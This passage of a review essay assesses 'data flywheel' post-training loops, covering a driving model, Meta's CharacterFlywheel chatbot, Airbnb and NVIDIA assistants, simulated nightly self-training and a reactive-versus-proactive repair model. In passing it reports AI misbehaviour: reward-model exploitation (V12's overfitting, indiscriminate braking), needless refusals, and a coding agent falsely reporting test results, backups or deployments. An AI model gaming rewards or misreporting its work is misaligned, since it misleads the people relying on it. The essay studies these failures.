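*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a model that drives a car. The system maps where the model fails, generates more training data for those kinds of situations, trains the model, and updates the map. On a sealed test, the full loop avoided collisions in 75.1% of critical situations. Two versions that trained over several rounds without using the failures levelled off at about 69%. One used equal amounts of data for each kind of situation, and the other used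 random data.

Another version used the map of failures but never updated it, and it stopped improving at 72.3%. Roughly half of the gain therefore came from targeting failures, and the other half from looking for new ones after each round. This is fairly direct evidence that repeating the loop helps, but it comes from a system that generates its own training data, and collisions are far easier to detect than a false test report. Even here the main measure could mislead, because one apparent improvement came from indiscriminate braking.

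### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* gives an unusually long record from a real product. It covers 15 versions, dated March 2024 to March 2025, of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

In each cycle, Meta sampled recent conversations, removed near-duplicates and limited any one character to 3% of the sample. Annotators compared alternative responses, rewrote poor ones and marked common failures such as needless refusals. Meta trained a preference model to predict the annotators' choices and used its scores in training the next version. It then typically ran a seven-day test with 10% of users on the new version and another 10% on the current one.

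These A/B tests measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of periods during the week in which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. The table shows the change from the version then in production, with approximate 95% margins:

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| V8 (August 2024) | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) |
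| V9 (September) | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) |
| V10 (September) | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) |
| V11 (October) | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) |
| V12 (November) | +0.05% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) |
| V13 (January 2025) | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) |
| V14 (February) | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) |
| V15 (March) | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) |

Meta reports that seven of the eight models beat the baseline on both measures, but the table shows that V8 also did slightly worse than the baseline on breadth. Four versions (V10, V11, V13 and V14) clearly gained on both measures, and two (V9 and V15) clearly gained on one.

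If every change had lasted, the combined change would be about 21% for breadth and 74% for depth. However, Meta published no test of the last version against the first, and some of a gain measured over one week may be due to novelty. Total engagement grew over the period, but *CharacterFlywheel* says that model updates don't account for all the growth.

Some of the gains came from new features, which a developer could add without recording any failures. V9 could generate images when users asked for them, and Meta measured a 1.7% gain in breadth from this, which was V9's entire gain. V10 began adding images without being asked, which Meta describes as the main reason for the next 2.1% gain.

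#### What the loop fixed

The most quoted figure after engagement is the fall in instruction violations, where a character breaks its creator's instructions, from 26.6% to 5.8%. Nearly all of this fall came before the launch. The rate dropped from 26.6% in V2 to 7.5% in V7, and the published series ends with V8, the first version after the launch. Internal users and experts held the test conversations and mildly challenged the character, and a language model graded the results. The fall is therefore evidence that repeated testing and annotation inside a company can work, but it is little evidence about learning from public use. On a broader set of prompts, violations fell less, from about 27% to 16%.

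Some repairs started from failures in live traffic. Meta's model sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of space. After the company trained against this, such loops became 57.8% less common in use. Meta also cut overused phrases by 60%. On a hard test set, the share of cases in which the model answered Hindi speakers in English fell from 75% to 1.5%. These before-and-after figures have no comparison group, but the faults are so specific that the repairs are the most likely explanation for the improvement.

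Other abilities also changed. The score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, fell from 70.0% for V8 to 55.8% for V14, although results on a mathematics benchmark improved slightly. Meta can presumably accept the lower programming score in a role-play chatbot, but it would be unacceptable in a coding product.

To isolate the value of recent data, Meta also trained two copies of the same model, one with prompts from conversations with the latest version and one with prompts from earlier versions. The copy with recent prompts did 10.6% better on depth and 1.6% better on breadth. The preference models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the annotators' choices in September's batch but only 57.2% in October's. Both results are reasons to keep collecting data, but neither compares failures with ordinary conversations.

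#### The version that fell short

Meta attributes V12's poor result to overfitting. The preference model scored V12's response higher than its predecessor's on 70.7% of prompts from users, but on only 43.7% of internal prompts. Training had apparently pushed the model towards responses that the preference model scored too highly. Meta concluded that the win rate based on the preference model's scores should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%, and reports that later versions stayed within that limit.

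The published figures don't support that threshold very well. A strict limit of 65% would have blocked V14 and V11, which had win rates of 68.1% and 66.5% on users' prompts and were among the most successful releases. The gap between the two sets of prompts looks like a better warning sign, since V12's gap of 27 points was by far the largest.

#### What users' reactions contributed

Users' reactions played a small part because Meta found that models predicting them were too easy to exploit when used as a direct reward. Meta tried predicting five kinds of reaction, including whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, but used predictions of only two, to help select example responses. Trained annotators provided the main training signal, so the 15 versions are better evidence for having people judge real conversations than for learning directly from users' reactions.

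#### What engagement leaves out

Higher engagement doesn't show that users were better off. Neither measure distinguishes a conversation that someone enjoyed from one they struggled to stop, and neither depends on whether the character told the truth. Engagement would be even more clearly a poor measure for a coding agent, because a programmer who has to ask three times for working code sends more messages than one who gets it the first time.

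Another weakness of depth is that it averages only over active users, and an update can change which users are active. If half the users send 2 messages a week and half send 20, the average is 11. An update that drives away all the light users would raise it to 20, even though nobody writes more. Breadth avoids this problem because it counts everyone in the test. V11, V13 and V14 gained on both depth and breadth, so lost users probably don't explain their results.

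### Single cycles at Airbnb and NVIDIA

Airbnb's loop meets a different part of the standard, because it includes a comparison with another way of collecting data. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that suggests replies to human support staff. Forty staff members annotated more than 5,000 cases as they worked. They chose the better of two suggestions, recorded whether they used it and why, rated the documents the system retrieved, and noted what was missing. Previously, annotators did similar work separately on old logs, and an update took three months. The new process reduced this to weeks.

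The headline improvements compare the new models with the system that was in place before. The fairer comparison is with models fine-tuned on the older kind of annotation:

| Measure | Before | Fine-tuned on separate annotation | Fine-tuned on annotation during work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 documents that are relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
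| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correct citations | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of the response | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Between 30% and 59% of the improvement remains after this comparison, depending on the measure. Even these figures may be too high, because the test cases came from the new annotation process, which favours models trained on the same kind of labels. Zhao and colleagues also don't report whether the two training sets were the same size.

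The benefit also depended on the model. The same data raised the helpfulness score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.379 to 0.606, but raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score only from 0.632 to 0.644. Staff adopted the new system's suggestions 4.5% more often than the old system's. These results come from one round of collection and training, and the researchers acknowledge that the study was too short to show how annotation would change over time.

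NVIDIA's evidence is more limited. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes NVInfo, an assistant that answers employees' questions about matters such as benefits and company policy. NVInfo received 495 thumbs-down ratings in three months. The team traced 26 of these (5.25%) to a router that sent the question to the wrong part of the system, and an estimated 3.2% to a step that rephrased the question badly. For example, the system expanded "RESS", the name of a team, to "Resource Planning" instead of "Real Estate and Site Services". The repairs addressed only these two kinds of error, which made up about 8.5% of the recorded failures.

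For routing, the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to replace one with 70 billion parameters. The new router was usefully faster, taking 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26, but its accuracy stayed at 96%. Little of its training data came from failures. The team added 32 corrections to 729 other examples, and 729 is also the number of thumbs-up ratings it had collected.

The rephrasing step's accuracy did rise, from 73.8% to 77.5%. However, the team used a language model to generate all 5,000 training and test examples from only four real failures. The new model may have learned how the generator writes, which would help it on this test but not with employees. With about 500 test examples, a difference of this size could also be due to chance if the two results are treated as independent. Shukla and colleagues report one cycle and don't compare users' ratings afterward.

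### Nightly training for up to a year

Kongsilp tested what happens over many more cycles by running 127 simulated deployments, the longest lasting a year. In each run, a small Qwen model did 30 tasks a day. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted, which Kongsilp calls lessons, and it used the updated weights the next day. Most runs used a simulated online shop, where the model had to find and buy a product that matched a request.

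The score was the average reward, from 0 to 100, on 50 tasks that the model never trained on. It started at about 13. In one experiment, the runs differed mainly in who selected the lessons:

| How the system selected lessons | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| By the true outcome | 62 | 63 |
| By the user's explicit verdict | – | 42 |
| By the model's own judgment | 55 | 27 |
| By the model's own judgment after hearing the user | 45 | 23 |
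| No training | – | 14 |

The self-judging models had improved after a week, but every run then declined. Five further runs, in which the model judged itself after hearing from the user, lasted a year. They peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, were back near their starting level by day 14 and ended the year at 5. The one year-long run that used the true outcome ended at 61. Performance also declined with all four designs for the trainable part of the model.

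#### How much do bad lessons explain?

Kongsilp attributes this to failed attempts getting into the lessons. Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, runs with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores, with a rank correlation of −0.81 (−1 would mean that the order was exactly reversed). The correlation was −0.61 without the runs that used the true outcome.

Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures and so has nothing else to learn from. Among the self-judging runs, the share of failures also barely distinguished good runs from bad ones. Unlike the runs that used the true outcome, the self-judging runs also retried rejected attempts and trained on the resulting preference pairs.

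The first night gives better evidence, since all the runs started at about the same level. In 20 runs, a separate model selected the lessons by reading the user's reactions. Seven of these runs learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of the seven ended with scores of 3 or below. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and it never accepted a lesson. No run accepted more than six lessons on the first night, so a single bad lesson could make up much of the training.

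Keeping most failures out of the lessons didn't stop scores from falling. A stricter version of the reaction reader accepted an attempt only if the user had clearly judged the result. Four of its five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the runs that used the true outcome. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or more in the runs that used the true outcome. Nobody knows whether learning from so few attempts caused the decline, because Kongsilp didn't run a version that used the true outcome but accepted only two lessons a day.

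#### When the customer can't see the result

The results were worse in the customer service simulations. Customers there couldn't see the outcome, and 80% of the accepted lessons came from failures they had thanked the agent for. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%.

Learning from the true outcome also did harm here. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 13%, even though every lesson was correct. About three quarters of the lessons came from airline tasks, which small models find easier than retail ones. The larger model's airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score in telecom support, on which it was not trained, fell from 32% to 10%. Training only on successes may therefore improve a model on tasks it already does well while making it worse at others. This result comes from three runs, with no untrained run for comparison.

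#### How far the simulations apply

The models had only 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and larger models may judge their own outputs better. All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the shop's customers. Most conditions had three to five runs.

The skill that the shop models gained and lost was also very simple. They had mostly learned to press the button that completes a purchase, and the collapsed models had stopped pressing it. Before training, the models bought something in only 19% of the test tasks, and usually ran out of steps first. After training on lessons chosen by the true outcome, they bought something in 99% of tasks, but the products matched the requests no better than before (the average reward per purchase was 67 before training and 63 after).

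The simulated loop also deployed each night's weights without testing them, so one bad night could spoil the next day's attempts, which the model then trained on the following night. Testing each version and restoring the previous one after a sharp drop in performance would have stopped most of these collapses early. The slow decline between days 14 and 60 would have been harder to stop this way, because performance fell only slightly each night.

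### Anticipating failures

A loop that works may still be slow to find rare failures. In *Position*, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should stop patching observed failures one at a time. They propose listing in advance the conditions a product must handle, and using each new failure to find and repair a group of related ones.

Their example is a driver-assistance system. A car using it hit a parked fire truck in 2023, and they cite a similar accident near a school bus in 2025. They think the company probably fixed the fire truck case but not the general problem of stopping for public service vehicles. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they infer the fix from a lack of further reported crashes with fire trucks, and the article they cite for the second accident is about a car knocking down child-sized dummies.

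The main argument is mathematical. Suppose there are $M$ undiscovered ways to fail, all equally likely to occur, and they fall into $K$ groups of equal size. Each cycle exposes one of them at random. A reactive developer tries to fix that one and succeeds with probability $p_R$. A proactive developer tries to fix its whole group and succeeds with the lower probability $p_P$. The expected numbers of cycles needed to fix everything are

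$$T_R = \frac{M}{p_R}\sum_{s=1}^{M}\frac{1}{s} \qquad\text{and}\qquad T_P = \frac{K}{p_P}\sum_{s=1}^{K}\frac{1}{s}.$$

The calculation uses the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to complete a set. The last few items take longest because by then most draws repeat items already collected. With 1,000 failures in 100 groups, and a chance of success per attempt of $p_R = 0.5$ for the reactive developer and $p_P = 0.25$ for the proactive one, the reactive developer needs about 15,000 cycles and the proactive one about 2,100. The reactive developer fixes the first half of the failures in only 9% of its cycles. The proactive developer would still need fewer cycles if its chance of success per attempt were only 7% of the reactive developer's.

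In the same example, the backlog of known but unfixed failures would also peak higher for the reactive developer, at about 250, compared with fewer than 100 for the proactive developer.

In their calculation, Chang and colleagues assume that failures fall into groups with a shared cause, and that the developer can recognise the right group from one example. They also assume that a reactive repair never helps with anything else, though training on one false test report might well prevent others. They acknowledge that the advantage disappears if each failure has its own cause, or if repairing a whole group is far harder than repairing one case. They ran no experiment, and they list how to construct the groups among the open problems.

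The assumption that all failures are equally likely also matters. In a real product, some failures occur thousands of times more often than others. A reactive developer encounters the common ones first, so the failures that remain after a year may affect few sessions. Fixing every kind of failure is worthwhile mainly when the rare ones are severe, as in driving or when a coding agent deletes a user's files.

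Even the proactive developer in this model repairs a group of failures only after the first one in that group has happened. The argument therefore counts more against fixing failures too narrowly than against recording them.

The driving experiment fits this reading, since training data spread equally across every kind of situation helped less than data aimed at observed failures. If the coding agent falsely reported a test result, the developer could write cases in which it might also falsely claim to have backed up a database or deployed the code. Some of those claims may never have appeared in a trace, so the developer would have to check that the agent actually makes them.
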